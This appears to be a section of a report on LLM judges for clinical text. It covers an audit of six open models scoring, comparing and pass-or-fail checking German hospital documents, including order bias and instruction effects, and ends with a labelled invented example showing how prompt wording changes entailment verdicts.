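### Scores, comparisons and pass-or-fail verdicts

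Evaluators can also change the kind of verdict they ask for. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, November 2026) tested six open models on German hospital texts in three formats. The judges scored summaries on several criteria (mostly from 1 to 5), chose the better of two discharge summaries, or decided whether a section of a letter to a cancer patient contained an error. The table shows agreement as Gwet's coefficient. The judges' range covers different models and prompts.

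| Format | Texts | Judges with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | Summaries of medical reports | 0.62 to 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Scores | Summaries of nursing records | 0.69 to 0.86 | 0.80 on the five-point criteria |
| Choice between two texts | Discharge summaries | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Pass or fail | Letters to cancer patients | 0.52 to 0.88 | 0.89 |

Agreement was lowest when the judges had to choose between two texts. The format may not be the cause, because each format used different texts and criteria. The coefficient for the five-point scores also gave partial credit for scores that were close but not identical, which raises those figures.

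The format clearly caused one problem. When Pakull and colleagues showed the judges the same two discharge summaries in the opposite order, the judges changed their choice in 17% to 34% of cases. A judge of contradictions could have a similar problem if it reads two statements side by side, but this audit did not test that.

The effect of detailed instructions also depended on the format. Adding the rules used to train the human raters made every model's five-point scores less accurate. In the pass-or-fail task, similar additions helped four of the six models catch 7 to 10 percentage points more of the serious errors, but MedGemma caught about 10 points fewer. No prompt improved any model's results in all three formats.

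The pass-or-fail results also show the trade-off between misses and false alarms. With the added rules, Qwen3-235B caught 90% of the serious errors, more than any other judge, but it had the lowest overall agreement with the experts (0.52) because it raised many false alarms. A version of the model that reasoned before answering was more precise but caught only 62%. The better choice depends on whether a clinician will review the flags or the evaluator will count them as errors automatically.

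### One claim under three prompts: an illustration

The following example is invented, and its verdicts are the ones each prompt calls for, not a model's output. The premise is a short record: "Knee pain on stairs for two years, easing with rest. X-ray normal. Advised strengthening exercises." The hypothesis is "The patient has osteoarthritis of the knee."

| Instruction | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
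| Flag anything the record does not directly state | Hallucinated | The record does not name osteoarthritis |
| Refute only on an explicit conflict, and treat silence as insufficient | Insufficient | The symptoms do not establish osteoarthritis, and a normal X-ray does not rule out an early case |
| Accept what a clinician could reasonably infer | Supported | The symptoms fit osteoarthritis |

The pair is neutral under the strict definitions. The literal prompt produces a false contradiction if the evaluator counts every "hallucinated" claim as contradicted. The inference prompt produces false support. Judgments under the inference prompt could also vary, since a clinician who gives more weight to the normal X-ray could reject the diagnosis.

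If the record also includes "Osteoarthritis ruled out," all three prompts call for rejecting the claim. A test of only such clear conflicts would make the prompts look equally good, so choosing between them also requires pairs that clinicians have labelled neutral.
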